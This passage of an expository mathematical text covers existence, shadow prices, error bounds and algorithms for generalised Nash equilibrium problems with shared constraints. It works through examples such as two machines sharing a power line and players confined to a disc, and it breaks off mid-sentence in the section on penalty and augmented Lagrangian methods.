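In the example, a tiny endowment of good 2 is enough. If the first consumer also owns 0.01 units of it, their income is e + 0.01(1 − e), which is never below 0.01. The most they can consume of good 1 then rises steadily as its price falls.

| Price of good 1 | Limit on good 1 if the consumer owns (1, 0) | Limit on good 1 if the consumer owns (1, 0.01) |
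|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.09 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.99 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 2.99 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |

The economy now has an equilibrium at e = 1/101. The first consumer sells their 0.01 units of good 2 and buys the second consumer's unit of good 1. The second consumer ends up with all 1.01 units of good 2, and both markets clear.

Arrow and Debreu call the assumption "clearly unrealistic", since hardly anyone starts with some of every good to sell. They keep it in their first theorem because it illustrates a principle that any such theorem has to include: everyone must own, or be able to supply, something that has a positive price at equilibrium. They also discuss Abraham Wald's example of an exchange economy without an equilibrium, in which each person starts with only one good.

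Arrow and Debreu's second theorem has much weaker assumptions. Each person must be able to supply at least one kind of labour that is always productive, meaning that more of it, without more of any other input, can raise the output of some good that everyone always wants. The economy as a whole must also be able to produce a surplus of every good. A zero wage for someone's only marketable labour could still cause a jump, so the proof first sets a small minimum price for these kinds of labour. This gives every consumer a Slater point, so the modified economy has an equilibrium. Arrow and Debreu then show that for some choice of the minimum, all these prices are above it, so the equilibrium survives when they remove the minimum.

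Even this weaker assumption can fail. If production needs labour and machines in fixed proportions and every machine is in use, an extra worker adds nothing. At any positive wage, people may offer more labour than firms can employ, and at a zero wage they may offer none. Arrow and Debreu connect this case with structural unemployment.

### Rosen's theorem for jointly convex games

When all the constraints are shared, one can prove existence without the reply sets. Rosen's theorem guarantees a generalised Nash equilibrium if X is non-empty, convex and compact and each player's cost is continuous in the profile and convex in that player's own action. It does not require a Slater point, or that every player have a permitted reply to every combination of the others' actions.

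The proof lets all the players revise their actions together, within X, while each evaluates the revision as if the others had stayed where they were. For profiles x and y in X, define

S(x, y) = J_1(y_1, x_-1) + … + J_N(y_N, x_-N),

and let R(x) be the set of all y in X that minimise S(x, y). (The combination (y_i, x_-i) may lie outside X, so the costs have to be defined there too.) Since X is compact and S is continuous, R(x) is not empty. Since S is a sum of functions convex in y, R(x) is convex. The set over which one minimises is always X, whatever x is, so lower semicontinuity is automatic. Kakutani's theorem then gives a profile x that belongs to R(x).

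Such a profile x is a generalised Nash equilibrium, by much the same argument as for a solution of the variational inequality. If player i alone switches to some y_i in X_i(x_-i), the new profile is still in X and only player i's term of S changes, so J_i(x) ≤ J_i(y_i, x_-i).

For the two machines, S(x, y) = (y_1 − 1)² + (y_2 − 1/2)², which does not depend on x. Its minimum over X is at (3/4, 1/4), so R maps every profile to that point, which is the variational equilibrium. More generally, when the costs are differentiable, every fixed point of R is a variational equilibrium. The gradient of S in y at y = x is the pseudo-gradient F(x), so y = x minimises S(x, y) over y in X exactly when F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in X. Rosen's method thus proves that a variational equilibrium exists, and multiplying each J_i in the sum by a weight r_i gives the weighted version. Slater's condition matters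 only for describing the result in terms of multipliers, as Rosen's definition of a normalised equilibrium does.

The game with 100 agents and a shared capacity of 120 therefore has an equilibrium if each agent's cost is continuous, and convex in that agent's own use, even though some combinations of local actions leave an agent with no permitted reply.

One might expect Rosen's theorem to be a special case of Arrow and Debreu's, at least when no reply set is empty. Calderón and Cotrina (2023), in *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen*, show that it does not follow directly. In their example, player 1 chooses a point (u, v) in the right half of the disc of radius 1 around (0, 1), and player 2 chooses a height h between 0 and 1. The joint feasible set is the solid half-cone with this half-disc as its base and its tip directly above the point (0, 0) on the rim. One can describe it by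 the constraint

u² + v² ≤ 2v(1 − h).

At (0, 0) both sides of the constraint are zero for every h, so player 2 may choose any height up to 1. Elsewhere on the curved rim, where u² + v² = 2v, player 2 may choose only 0. As player 1 moves along the rim away from (0, 0), player 2's reply set therefore shrinks immediately from the whole interval to a single point. The reply map is not lower semicontinuous, even though X is convex and compact with nonempty interior and player 2 always has a permitted reply.

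Calderón and Cotrina prove that such a jump cannot happen when two players each choose one number and the pair must lie in a compact convex set X. They also point out that Ponstein had already derived Rosen's result from Arrow and Debreu's in the case where X has only flat sides.

For the general case, they give a short proof that turns the problem into an ordinary game between two fictitious players. The first chooses x in X to be as close as possible to y, and the second chooses y in X to minimise S(x, y). Each player can choose any point in X regardless of what the other does, so the standard existence theorem applies. At a Nash equilibrium the first player matches the second exactly, so x = y, and x is a generalised Nash equilibrium of the original game. *Inverse maximum theorems and some consequences* (Cotrina and Fierro, 2022) shows that even Arrow and Debreu's existence result and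 the standard theorem for ordinary games can each be derived from the other. Letting the permitted actions depend on the other players makes the conditions harder to check, but it does not require a more powerful fixed-point theorem.

Arrow and Debreu need only quasi-convex costs, but Rosen's proof uses convex ones because it sums the players' costs, and a sum of quasi-convex functions need not be quasi-convex. For example, the square roots of |y_1| and |y_2| are each quasi-convex, but their sum is 1 at (1, 0) and at (0, 1) and about 1.41 halfway between. The minimisers of S then may not form a convex set, as Kakutani's theorem requires. In *A note on coupled constraint Nash games*, Bueno, Calderon and Cotrina (2022) prove existence for quasi-convex costs on any non-empty, convex and compact X. They replace the gradients in the variational inequality with directions that point away from the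 set of actions that would lower each player's cost. Other results relax the convexity of the sets themselves, including those of Jordan and Kamgarpour and of Blagojević and Schütte (2025), in *Topology of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem*.

### A Slater point without an equilibrium

Rosen's theorem does not extend to non-shared constraints, even when the feasible profiles form a convex set with a Slater point. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove this with a game in which two players choose numbers between 0 and 1 and each wants their own number to be as low as possible. Each player's constraint concerns only what the other does:

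- player 1 must satisfy 1/2 − x_2 ≤ 0;
- player 2 must satisfy 1/2 − x_1 ≤ 0.

The feasible profiles are those in which both numbers are at least 1/2. They form a square, which is convex and compact, and the costs and constraints are all linear. The profile (0.75, 0.75) satisfies both constraints with a margin of 0.25. But there is no equilibrium. At any feasible profile, player 1 can gain by dropping to 0, because player 1's constraint does not depend on x_1. The drop violates player 2's constraint, but the definition of equilibrium requires player 1 to satisfy only player 1's own constraint. Player 2 can gain in the same way.

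Each player's reply set is the whole interval from 0 to 1 when the other player chooses at least 0.5, and empty otherwise. These sets violate Debreu's condition, as the paper notes. The paper misprints them as the interval from 0.5 to 1 for both players. With the misprinted sets, (0.5, 0.5) would be an equilibrium, contrary to the proposition, and the deviation to 0 that the proof relies on would not be allowed.

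Rosen's argument fails on this game at the step that requires shared constraints. The sum y_1 + y_2 has its minimum over the square at (0.5, 0.5), so R has a fixed point there. The next step assumes that every action in a player's reply set keeps the profile inside the joint feasible set. But player 1 is allowed to move to 0, which takes the profile outside the square, so minimising over the square does not rule out that move. If the players shared both constraints, neither could go below 0.5, and (0.5, 0.5) would be the only equilibrium.

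### Actions that are functions

In some models, an action is a whole function, such as the rate of gas flow into a pipeline over a day. Bongarti and Hintermüller study such games, where equations for the physical transport of energy can link the players' choices.

Compactness is harder to obtain there, because a closed and bounded set of functions need not be compact. Suppose a single decision-maker chooses a continuous function with values between 0 and 1 over one unit of time, and wants it to be as high as possible in the first half and as low as possible in the second. A steeper drop at the midpoint always improves the result, but no best choice exists because the ideal function would have to jump there, and so would not be continuous. Bongarti and Hintermüller illustrate the difficulty with a game from earlier work, in which two players choose non-negative continuous functions that may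 add up to at most 1 at every moment, and each gains from having a larger function. The game has a generalised Nash equilibrium, although they state that it has none. If both players choose the constant 1/2, neither can increase their function anywhere.

Lower semicontinuity is often hard to verify in such models, so Bongarti and Hintermüller replace it with a condition on the graph of each reply map. One such condition is that the graph is convex, which is often easy to check. However, convex graphs do not guarantee an equilibrium when some reply sets are empty, as in Jordan and Kamgarpour's game, where both graphs are convex but no equilibrium exists.

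## What a strictly feasible point adds: bounded prices and error bounds

Rosen's theorem guarantees a variational equilibrium even without a Slater point, but it does not guarantee the common multipliers, or shadow prices, that are a main reason for selecting such an equilibrium. In a jointly convex game, Slater's condition ensures that these multipliers exist, and the margin by which a Slater point satisfies the constraints limits their size. This margin also limits how far a profile that slightly violates the constraints can be from the joint feasible set.

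### Why prices exist at a variational equilibrium

Let x* be a variational equilibrium, so that F(x*)·(y − x*) ≥ 0 for every y in X. Since F(x*) is a fixed list of numbers, x* minimises the linear function F(x*)·y over X. This is a problem with a single decision-maker, and we can ask Slater's original question about it: are there prices λ_1, …, λ_m ≥ 0 such that

F(x*)·(y − x*) + λ_1g_1(y) + … + λ_mg_m(y) ≥ 0 for every y in A?

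Here y can be any profile in the local sets, including one that violates the shared constraints. If such prices exist, they are the multipliers. When y = x*, the sum cannot be negative and no term can be positive, so λ_jg_j(x*) = 0 for every j. The left-hand side is therefore smallest at x*, which gives the stationarity condition.

To find the prices, consider all lists of numbers (u_1, …, u_m, w) for which some y in A has g_j(y) ≤ u_j for every j and F(x*)·(y − x*) ≤ w. These lists form a convex set, because the g_j are convex. No list in the set has only negative entries, since that would require a feasible profile with F(x*)·(y − x*) < 0. A hyperplane therefore separates the set from the lists with only negative entries. In other words, there are non-negative weights μ_0, μ_1, …, μ_m, not all zero, such that

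μ_0F(x*)·(y − x*) + μ_1g_1(y) + … + μ_mg_m(y) ≥ 0 for every y in A.

If μ_0 is positive, dividing by it gives the prices. If μ_0 is zero, the cost terms vanish, and μ_1g_1(y) + … + μ_mg_m(y) is never negative on A. But at a Slater point every g_j is negative and at least one weight is positive, so the sum is negative there. This contradiction rules out μ_0 = 0, and it is the only step that uses a Slater point.

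The version that allows μ_0 = 0 leads to the Fritz John conditions, which hold at an optimum without any constraint qualification. In Osborne's example, where the objective is to minimise −x subject to x² ≤ 0, these conditions hold only with μ_0 = 0.

*Distributed Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking of N-Coalition Games* (2021) uses a geometric form of the argument. A direction is outward at x* if it makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with every move from x* into the set. The variational inequality holds exactly when −F(x*) is zero or outward for X. Under Slater's condition, every outward direction of X is the sum of an outward direction of A (or zero) and non-negative multiples of the gradients of the active constraints. The coefficients of those gradients are the multipliers. Without a Slater point, this decomposition can fail. For example, the constraint max(0, x)² ≤ 0 allows only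 x ≤ 0, so the direction to the right is outward at 0, but the constraint's slope there is zero, so no multiple of it points to the right.

### How high the prices can be

Let z be a Slater point with margin s, so that g_j(z) ≤ −s for every j. Putting y = z into the inequality that defines the prices gives

0 ≤ F(x*)·(z − x*) + λ_1g_1(z) + … + λ_mg_m(z) ≤ F(x*)·(z − x*) − s(λ_1 + … + λ_m),

and therefore

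λ_1 + … + λ_m ≤ F(x*)·(z − x*)/s.

The numerator uses the slopes at x* to estimate how much the players' costs would rise in total if each moved to their part of z. Dividing by the margin gives a cost per unit of slack.

For the two machines, x* = (3/4, 1/4) and F(x*) = (−1/2, −1/2). The Slater point (0, 0) has margin 1, so the bound is

(−1/2)(−3/4) + (−1/2)(−1/4) = 1/2,

which is exactly the price. Any other Slater point gives the same answer, because the game has only one constraint, which is linear, and no local bounds.

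One can evaluate the bound without knowing the equilibrium x* by replacing x* with the profile that makes the bound largest. With z = (0, 0), the numerator at a profile x is 2x_1(1 − x_1) + x_2(1 − 2x_2). This is never more than 5/8, so the price is at most 5/8.

Such a bound is useful when the price is a variable. *Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in a Class of Convex Games* (2017) relates the variational equilibria to the Nash equilibria of an ordinary game in which prices are chosen alongside the actions. We can picture an extra player who raises the price when the line is overloaded and lowers it when there is spare capacity. Prices have no upper limit, so the standard existence theorem does not directly apply. Capping the price at 5/8 makes the extra player's local set compact without losing the equilibrium. A cap of 0.4 would be too low, because the machines overload the line at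 that price.

The multiplier on the shared constraint can be very large when the Slater margin is small. Suppose that two players have costs (x_1 − 2)² and (x_2 − 2)² and share the constraint x_1² + x_2² − r² ≤ 0, which confines the profile to a disc of radius r. The Slater point with the largest margin, r², is the centre of the disc. At the variational equilibrium both actions equal r/√2, and stationarity, 2(x_i − 2) + 2λx_i = 0, gives λ = 2√2/r − 1, which grows without bound as r approaches 0.

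| Radius | Margin at the centre | Common price | Bound from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.83 | 3.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 27.3 | 54.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 281.8 | 563.7 |

At r = 0 the players have only one feasible profile, (0, 0), and no multiplier exists. The bound from the centre is always twice the multiplier. A Slater point closer to the equilibrium can give a tighter bound despite its smaller margin. For r = 1, the point (0.5, 0.5) has a margin of 0.5 and gives a bound of 2.14.

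These prices are high partly because they measure the saving per unit of r². When r is small, a tiny increase in r² increases the radius by a large proportion. If the players write the same limit as √(x_1² + x_2²) − r ≤ 0, the price becomes 4√2 − 2r, which is below 5.66 for every positive radius.

A small margin also does not always mean a high price. If the two machines can only draw from the line and its capacity C is below 1/2, player 1 takes all the capacity at the variational equilibrium and the price is 2(1 − C). The largest margin is C, at (0, 0). As C approaches zero, the price approaches only 2, because the numerator of the bound shrinks along with the margin.

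### Equilibria without a price

The bound holds at variational equilibria. A joint Slater point does not guarantee that players have multipliers at other generalised Nash equilibria, as the disc of radius 1 shows. Each player wants to choose 2, so each chooses the largest value the other's action permits. The equilibria are therefore all the points on the circle with x_1 ≥ 0 and x_2 ≥ 0, including the endpoints (1, 0) and (0, 1).

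Where x_i is positive, player i's own stationarity condition gives

λ_i = (2 − x_i)/x_i.

Player 1's multiplier is 19 at x_1 = 0.1 and 199 at x_1 = 0.01. At (0, 1), player 1's reply set contains only the action 0, and stationarity would require −4 + λ_1·0 = 0, so player 1 has no multiplier. Player 2's multiplier there is 1. The variational equilibrium is the midpoint of the arc, where both players have the multiplier 2√2 − 1, or about 1.83. The joint Slater point (0, 0), with its margin of 1, is available in all of these cases.

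The bound does not extend to the rest of the arc because its proof compares x* with z, a move by both players. At any other equilibrium, player 1's optimality condition covers only moves by player 1, who cannot reach (0, 0) alone. What matters is the slack that player 1 can create with the other player's action fixed. If y_i is a reply that leaves slack s_i > 0 in a single shared constraint, then

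λ_i ≤ (J_i(y_i, x_-i) − J_i(x))/s_i.

At a point (x_1, x_2) on the arc, switching player 1's strategy to 0 leaves slack 1 − x_2² = x_1² and raises player 1's cost by 4x_1 − x_1². Dividing the cost increase by the slack gives the bound (4 − x_1)/x_1. At x_1 = 0.1 the bound is 39, about twice the actual multiplier, and it grows without limit as the point approaches (0, 1).

*Distributed robust adaptive equilibrium computation for generalized convex games* (2015) contains bounds of both kinds, but the one based on a joint Slater point is too broad because it includes equilibria at which the players have different multipliers. The disc is a counterexample. The proof uses convexity in the whole profile, but each multiplier multiplies only the gradient with respect to one player's own action. If all the players have the same multiplier for a shared constraint, these partial gradients combine into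 the full gradient and the argument works. The paper also uses the largest slack among the constraints, but a bound on every multiplier requires the smallest.

The equilibrium on the arc with x_1 = 0.1 is normalised, in Rosen's sense, for weights of roughly 1 and 19. The multipliers are bounded for any fixed weights, but approaching (0, 1) requires the ratio of player 1's weight to player 2's to tend to zero.

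Small changes to a game need not restore a missing multiplier. Shikhman (2022), in *On local uniqueness of normalized Nash equilibria*, gives an example with three variables in which a player has no multipliers despite a joint Slater point, and notes that the failure survives small changes to the costs and constraints. Shifting the disc slightly or changing its radius doesn't restore the multiplier either, because the disc still has a highest point, where player 1 has only one permitted action and player 2 still wants to go higher.

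Conversely, a variational equilibrium has common multipliers even if one player has no slack of their own at that point. Suppose player 1's cost is instead x_1², so that player 1 prefers 0. The variational equilibrium is then (0, 1). Player 1 still has only one permitted action, and any non-negative multiplier satisfies player 1's condition. Player 2's condition requires the multiplier to be 1, so the common price is 1, which is within the bound of 2 given by the Slater point (0, 0).

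Kanzow and Steck (2016), in *Augmented Lagrangian Methods for the Solution of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, show that when constraints are not shared, too, joint and player-by-player qualifications can each hold without the other. Suppose player 1 must keep x_1 ≤ 0 and player 2 must keep x_1 + x_2² ≤ 0. The profile (−1, 0) satisfies both strictly, but at (0, 0) player 2's constraint becomes x_2² ≤ 0, which no x_2 satisfies strictly. In another example, each player can loosen their own constraint alone, but near the profile in question any joint move that loosens one constraint tightens the other, to a first approximation.

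They also study sequences of approximate solutions, such as those an algorithm produces. The multipliers along such a sequence stay bounded if, at its limit, each player can loosen all their active constraints at once by changing only their own action, and a small change loosens them in proportion to its size. Player 1 can't do this at (0, 1) on the disc, and the multipliers go to infinity along the arc towards that point.

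### Linear limits

The disc causes trouble because its edge is curved. Suppose the same two players must instead choose non-negative numbers with x_1 + x_2 ≤ 1. The equilibria are the profiles (a, 1 − a) with a between 0 and 1, and the ends are again (1, 0) and (0, 1). For positive a, player 1's multiplier is 2(2 − a), which is below 4. At (0, 1), player 1 again has only one permitted action and no Slater point, but now every multiplier from 4 upwards works. At a price of 4 or more per unit, player 1 would choose 0 even without the shared constraint, given that negative numbers are not allowed.

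Here the shared constraints are affine and the local sets are flat-sided, so this is the exception in which a variational equilibrium has multipliers even without a Slater point. Every other generalised Nash equilibrium has them too, because each player's own problem has only affine constraints.

When a constraint is curved, there may be no finite price for relaxing it. If the cost is −x and the constraint x² ≤ 0 is relaxed to x² ≤ ε, the best choice moves from 0 to √ε and the cost falls by √ε. The reduction per unit of relaxation is 1/√ε, which grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so no finite price can match it. When the cost and the constraints are linear, the lowest cost is a piecewise linear function of ε, so the reduction per unit stays finite. The same reasoning applies to a variational equilibrium x*, which minimises the linear cost F(x*)·y over feasible y.

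The local sets have to be flat-sided too. In the earlier example, a player chooses a point (u, v) in the disc of radius 1 around (0, 1), subject to v ≤ 0, so the only permitted choice is (0, 0). If the cost is −u, no price on v is high enough to keep the player there. Moving a small distance u along the edge of the disc raises v by about u²/2, so for small enough u the gain exceeds the charge.

Affine constraints guarantee that multipliers exist, but not that they are bounded. Suppose the 100 agents who each need at least 1 unit and share a capacity of 100 each have the cost (x_i − 2)². The only feasible profile gives everyone 1 unit, and at that point each agent's cost falls at a rate of 2 per extra unit. Every price of 2 or more supports this profile, because no agent then gains by using more than 1 unit. The lowest of these prices, 2, is the saving per unit from a small increase in capacity.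 No price measures the effect of reducing the capacity, because then no profile is feasible.

If the capacity rises to 100 + s, with s between 0 and 100, the price is 2 − s/50 and is unique. More generally, when a variational equilibrium has multipliers, they form a bounded set if and only if Slater's condition holds. The margin formula shows that they are bounded under Slater's condition. Conversely, suppose there is no Slater point. The separation argument, applied to the constraints alone, then gives weights d_j ≥ 0, not all zero, with d_1g_1(y) + … + d_mg_m(y) ≥ 0 for every y in A. Adding any positive multiple of these weights to valid multipliers gives valid multipliers again, so the set is unbounded.

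### From small violations to small distances

Computed profiles rarely satisfy every constraint exactly. An error bound is useful because one can measure the violation directly, whereas the distance to the joint feasible set is usually harder to calculate.

Suppose that x lies in A and violates the constraints by v, meaning that the largest g_j(x) is v > 0. Let z be a Slater point with margin s. Consider the mixture

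y = (s·x + v·z)/(s + v).

It lies in A, and by convexity

g_j(y) ≤ (s·v − v·s)/(s + v) = 0

for every j, so y is feasible. Its distance from x is v/(s + v) times the distance between x and z. Hence x lies within v/s times its distance from z of the joint feasible set. Tatarenko and colleagues prove their error bound in this way.

Without the shared limit, the two machines would choose (1, 1/2), which exceeds the capacity of 1 by v = 1/2. Mixing in the Slater point (0, 0) scales both machines back by a third, to (2/3, 1/3). This profile is about 0.37 from (1, 1/2), while the nearest feasible profile is about 0.35 away. The error bound on that smallest distance is 0.56, which is valid but not tight.

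If X is bounded, the same factor works for every x. The distance from x to y is v/s times the distance from y to z. Since y and z both lie in X, this is at most v/s times the diameter of X, the greatest distance between two of its points. Stephen Robinson proved this form of the bound, and *Error bound results for convex inequality systems via conjugate duality* (2010) sharpens it. For the disc of radius 1, with the centre as the Slater point, the bound is 2v. The profile (0.8, 0.8) has v = 0.28, so the bound places it within 0.56 of the disc, and its true distance is about 0.13.

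For unbounded sets, a Slater point may not give a single factor that works everywhere, as *A stroll in the jungle of error bounds* (2017) points out. Tatarenko and colleagues give the example

√(x_1² + x_2²) − x_1 − 1 ≤ 0,

which describes the inside of a parabola and has a Slater point at (0, 0). The profiles (12, 6) and (1200, 50) both lie about 1 unit outside the parabola, but their violations are about 0.42 and 0.04. Further out, the violation tends to zero while the distance stays close to 1. The mixture argument still holds, but its factor grows with the distance from the Slater point. *On Error Bounds of Inequalities in Asplund Spaces* (2023) describes how Olvi Mangasarian obtained a global bound by adding a condition on the constraints' behaviour far away.

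Without a Slater point, no multiple of the constraint violation may bound the distance to the feasible set, even close to that set. For example, the constraint a² ≤ 0 permits only a = 0. Any other a is at distance |a| from the feasible set but violates the constraint by only a², so the ratio of distance to violation is 1/|a|, which grows without limit as a approaches 0. Kanzow and Steck accept violations of up to 10⁻⁸ in their numerical tests. Here, that tolerance would accept a = 0.0001, whose distance from the feasible set is ten thousand times its violation.

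Linear systems are again an exception. Alan Hoffman's 1952 theorem gives a single factor for any feasible system of finitely many affine inequalities, with or without a Slater point. Suppose the 100 agents with capacity 100 each use at least 1 unit and use a total of 100 + v. Their excesses add up to v, so their profile lies within v of the only feasible one. But Hoffman's factor can be large. The constraints x_2 − 0.01x_1 ≤ 0 and −x_2 − 0.01x_1 ≤ 0 describe a narrow wedge with its tip at (0, 0). The point (−1, 0) violates each constraint by only 0.01 but is 1 unit from the wedge, so the factor is at least 100.

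All these bounds are on the distance from a profile to X, and all the players may have to change their actions to reach X. A single player may be unable to restore feasibility. On the disc, if player 2 chooses 1.001 and player 1 chooses 0, the profile is 0.001 from X, but player 1's reply set is empty. Kanzow and Steck therefore also prove an error bound for each player, on the distance from the player's action to their reply set. It holds near a profile where the player can loosen all their active constraints by changing only their own action.

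An error bound limits the charge needed to enforce the constraints. Suppose every profile in A that violates the constraints by v lies within κv of X. Moving that far changes the linear cost F(x*)·y by at most κv times the length of F(x*), so violating the constraints by v can save at most that much. A charge of κ times the length of F(x*) per unit of violation therefore removes the gain. For the machines, κ and the length of F(x*) are both 1/√2, so the charge is 1/2, the same as the price. For the constraint a² ≤ 0 and the cost −a, no charge is enough, because at a charge of ρ per unit of violation the best choice is a = 1/(2ρ), which violates the constraint however large ρ is.

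Ba and Pang build on this relation to replace shared constraints with penalties. They warn that a penalty can work for each player's problem separately but fail for the game, because each player's problem depends on the others' actions.

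## Computing an equilibrium under a convex shared limit

Kakutani's theorem proves that an equilibrium exists but gives no efficient way to find one. *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points* (Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis, 2023) proves that finding an approximate equilibrium of a concave game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm solves them. The result holds even if each player's actions form a box and each payoff is a low-degree polynomial, strongly concave in the player's own action. These games have no shared limit, and their boxes contain points strictly inside every bound, so a Slater point does not make the problem easier.

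A condition on the costs does. The pseudo-gradient F is strongly monotone with constant μ > 0 if

(F(y) − F(x))·(y − x) ≥ μ|y − x|² for all x and y in A,

and monotone if this holds with μ = 0. Costs that are strongly convex in each player's own action are not enough. Suppose two players choose numbers between −1 and 1 and have costs x_1²/2 + 3x_1x_2 and x_2²/2 + 3x_1x_2. The profiles (0, 0), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are all equilibria, and players who take small steps down their own slopes move away from (0, 0) after almost any disturbance. If 1/2 replaces the 3, F is strongly monotone, (0, 0) is the only equilibrium, and small enough steps bring the players closer to it by a fixed proportion each time.

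With a shared limit, a central operator who sees all the actions can let the players take such a step, then move the result to the nearest profile in X. For the two machines, steps of 0.25 lead from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.25) and then to (0.75, 0.375), which is 0.125 over the limit. The operator takes 0.0625 off each, and the players continue from (0.6875, 0.3125). This method uses only the set X, not the functions that describe it, so it does not need a Slater point. But with curved constraints, as Tatarenko and colleagues point out, finding the nearest profile is usually an optimisation problem in itself, and no player can solve it without knowing everyone's actions. The methods below avoid this problem.

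### Adjusting a price

Suppose the operator only posts a price λ for using the line. Each player takes a step down the slope of their cost plus the price, and the operator then raises the price if the line is overloaded and lowers it if there is room to spare:

- x_1 becomes x_1 − 0.25(2(x_1 − 1) + λ)
- x_2 becomes x_2 − 0.25(2(x_2 − 1/2) + λ)
- λ becomes the larger of 0 and λ + 0.25(x_1 + x_2 − 1), using the new actions

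Starting from (0, 0) and a price of 0, this gives the following sequence.

| Step | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.430 | 1.297 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.907 | 0.438 | 1.346 | 0.192 |
| 10 | 0.786 | 0.287 | 1.073 | 0.483 |
| 15 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 1.000 | 0.505 |

The actions converge to the variational equilibrium (3/4, 1/4) and the price to 1/2, but the line is overloaded from step 2 to step 14. Some overload is unavoidable because the price has to rise from 0 to 1/2, and it rises only while the total exceeds the capacity. The operator can reduce the overload by starting the price at 5/8, the upper bound on the equilibrium price obtained from the Slater point (0, 0). This cuts the largest total from 1.346 to 1.074. If the limit is a fuse that blows at 1.05, neither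 run is acceptable, and the players would have to finish the calculation before drawing any power.

Slater's condition matters for price adjustment because it guarantees that the price the method looks for exists. With a single shared constraint and no Slater point, the constraint function is never negative on the local sets, so the price can never fall. This is harmless for the 100 agents with capacity 100 and costs (x_i − 2)², since any price of 2 or more keeps each x_i at its minimum. But if a single player minimises −x subject to x² ≤ 0, no price is high enough to hold x at 0. The price λ keeps rising, and the player's step takes x to (1 − λ/2)x + 1/4. Once λ exceeds 4, the coefficient of x is below −1, and each step overshoots by more than the last.

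Curved constraints cause a milder form of this problem even when a price exists. On the disc of radius 0.1, where two players both want to choose 2, the common price is 27.3. If the operator holds the price there, the players' choices converge only if the step size is below 1/(1 + 27.3), or about 0.035. A higher price would require smaller steps. According to Tatarenko and colleagues, price methods with constant steps therefore lose their guarantees under nonlinear constraints. The usual remedy is to adjust the step size during the run, which requires central coordination. A bound on the price from a Slater point can help here too, because it shows in advance how small the steps may have to be.

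### Doing without a coordinator

Yi and Pavel developed a price method for linear shared constraints that has no central operator. Each agent knows its own cost function, its local set and its part of the shared constraint. For the machines, each operator might know its own consumption and a nominal share of 1/2, but not the total capacity or the other's share. An agent also observes the actions that directly affect its cost, and it exchanges a local copy λ_i of the price and an auxiliary variable z_i with its neighbours in a communication network.

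The auxiliary variable z_i is necessary because the shares are only nominal. At (3/4, 1/4), player 1 uses 1/4 more than its share and player 2 uses 1/4 less. If each player adjusted its price using only this difference, player 1's price would keep rising and player 2's would keep falling. Each player i therefore increases z_i whenever its price is above its neighbours' prices, and subtracts the difference between z_i and its neighbours' values from its apparent overuse. At the equilibrium, z_1 − z_2 is 1/4 (if the link between the two players has weight 1), which in effect moves 1/4 from player 2's share to player 1's. Each player's apparent overuse is then zero, and the two prices are equal.

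In each round, an agent takes a step down the slope of its cost plus its local price and moves the result back into its local set. It then updates z_i, and then its price. The price update uses the extrapolated value 2x_i′ − x_i instead of the new action x_i′, as though the agent were about to repeat its latest move.

Linear costs show the benefit of extrapolation most clearly. Suppose a single user values each unit at 1 and may take at most one unit. With the simple rule and steps of 0.25, the action and the price circle around their equilibrium values, both 1, without getting any closer. With extrapolation they spiral inwards, and their distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 3 per cent per step. Strongly monotone costs already provide some damping, which is why the simple rule worked for the machines.

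The name "operator splitting" comes from the proof. The conditions for an equilibrium with a common price form one system of equations and inclusions, which Yi and Pavel split into two parts. They evaluate the slopes of the costs and the disagreement between local prices at the current point. They evaluate the remaining terms, including the local sets and the link between actions and prices, at the next point. The extrapolation and the choice of step sizes let them find that next point with simple projections.

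Convergence requires that F be strongly monotone and Lipschitz continuous (its values change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the profile), that the communication network be connected with every link carrying information both ways, and that the step sizes be small enough. For the machines, the formulas in the paper allow any fixed steps below 1/2 for the actions, 1/3 for the auxiliary variables and 1/4 for the prices. Under these conditions, a weighted distance to the solution never increases from one round to the next, the actions converge to the variational equilibrium, and all the local prices converge to the same value. The theorem does not give a convergence rate or guarantee that the actions stay within the limit before they converge. For example, with action steps close to 1/2, the first round takes the machines from (0, 0) almost to (1, 1/2).

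The proof uses Slater's condition only to show that the system has a solution, meaning that a common multiplier exists. Because the constraints are linear, we could instead assume that the local sets are polyhedral and X is non-empty.

### Charging for violations

A penalty method removes the shared limit and adds a charge for exceeding it to every player's cost, which leaves an ordinary game. The smoothest choice is a quadratic charge. If each machine operator pays (ρ/2)v² when the line is overloaded by v, the equilibrium of the new game has

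v = 1/(2(1 + ρ)).

With ρ = 9 the overload is 0.05, and with ρ = 99 it is 0.005. It is never zero, because the charge has zero slope at v = 0 and so does not deter very small violations. The overload vanishes only as the weight ρ goes to infinity, and large weights make the penalised games hard to solve numerically.

Exact penalisation uses a penalty that enforces the limit at a finite weight. Suppose each operator's penalty is ρv instead. If ρ is below 1/2, the players overload the line by 1/2 − ρ. If ρ is at least 1/2, every equilibrium of the penalised game respects the limit. This penalty cannot leave both machines stuck at 2, as an infinite penalty on infeasible profiles can, because it falls whenever an operator reduces the overload, even if some overload remains.

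The penalty weight ρ also affects which generalised Nash equilibria of the original game remain equilibria of the penalised game. At ρ = 1/2, only the variational equilibrium remains. At ρ = 0.6, the equilibria are the profiles (a, 1 − a) with a between 0.7 and 0.8, and for ρ ≥ 1 all the generalised Nash equilibria remain. With a single shared constraint, an equilibrium remains exactly when every player has a multiplier of at most ρ. On the disc, the equilibrium (0, 1) does not remain for any finite ρ, because player 1 has no multiplier there.

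Ba and Pang penalise only the coupled constraints and leave the local sets unchanged. Their theorems rely on error bounds, a descent assumption and, in some cases, a Slater-type condition for the coupled constraints. These penalties have a kink at v = 0, which Kanzow and Steck note makes the penalised games hard to solve. They propose an augmented Lagrangian method instead.

This method keeps the quadratic charge but adds an estimate u of the price. Each player's penalty is

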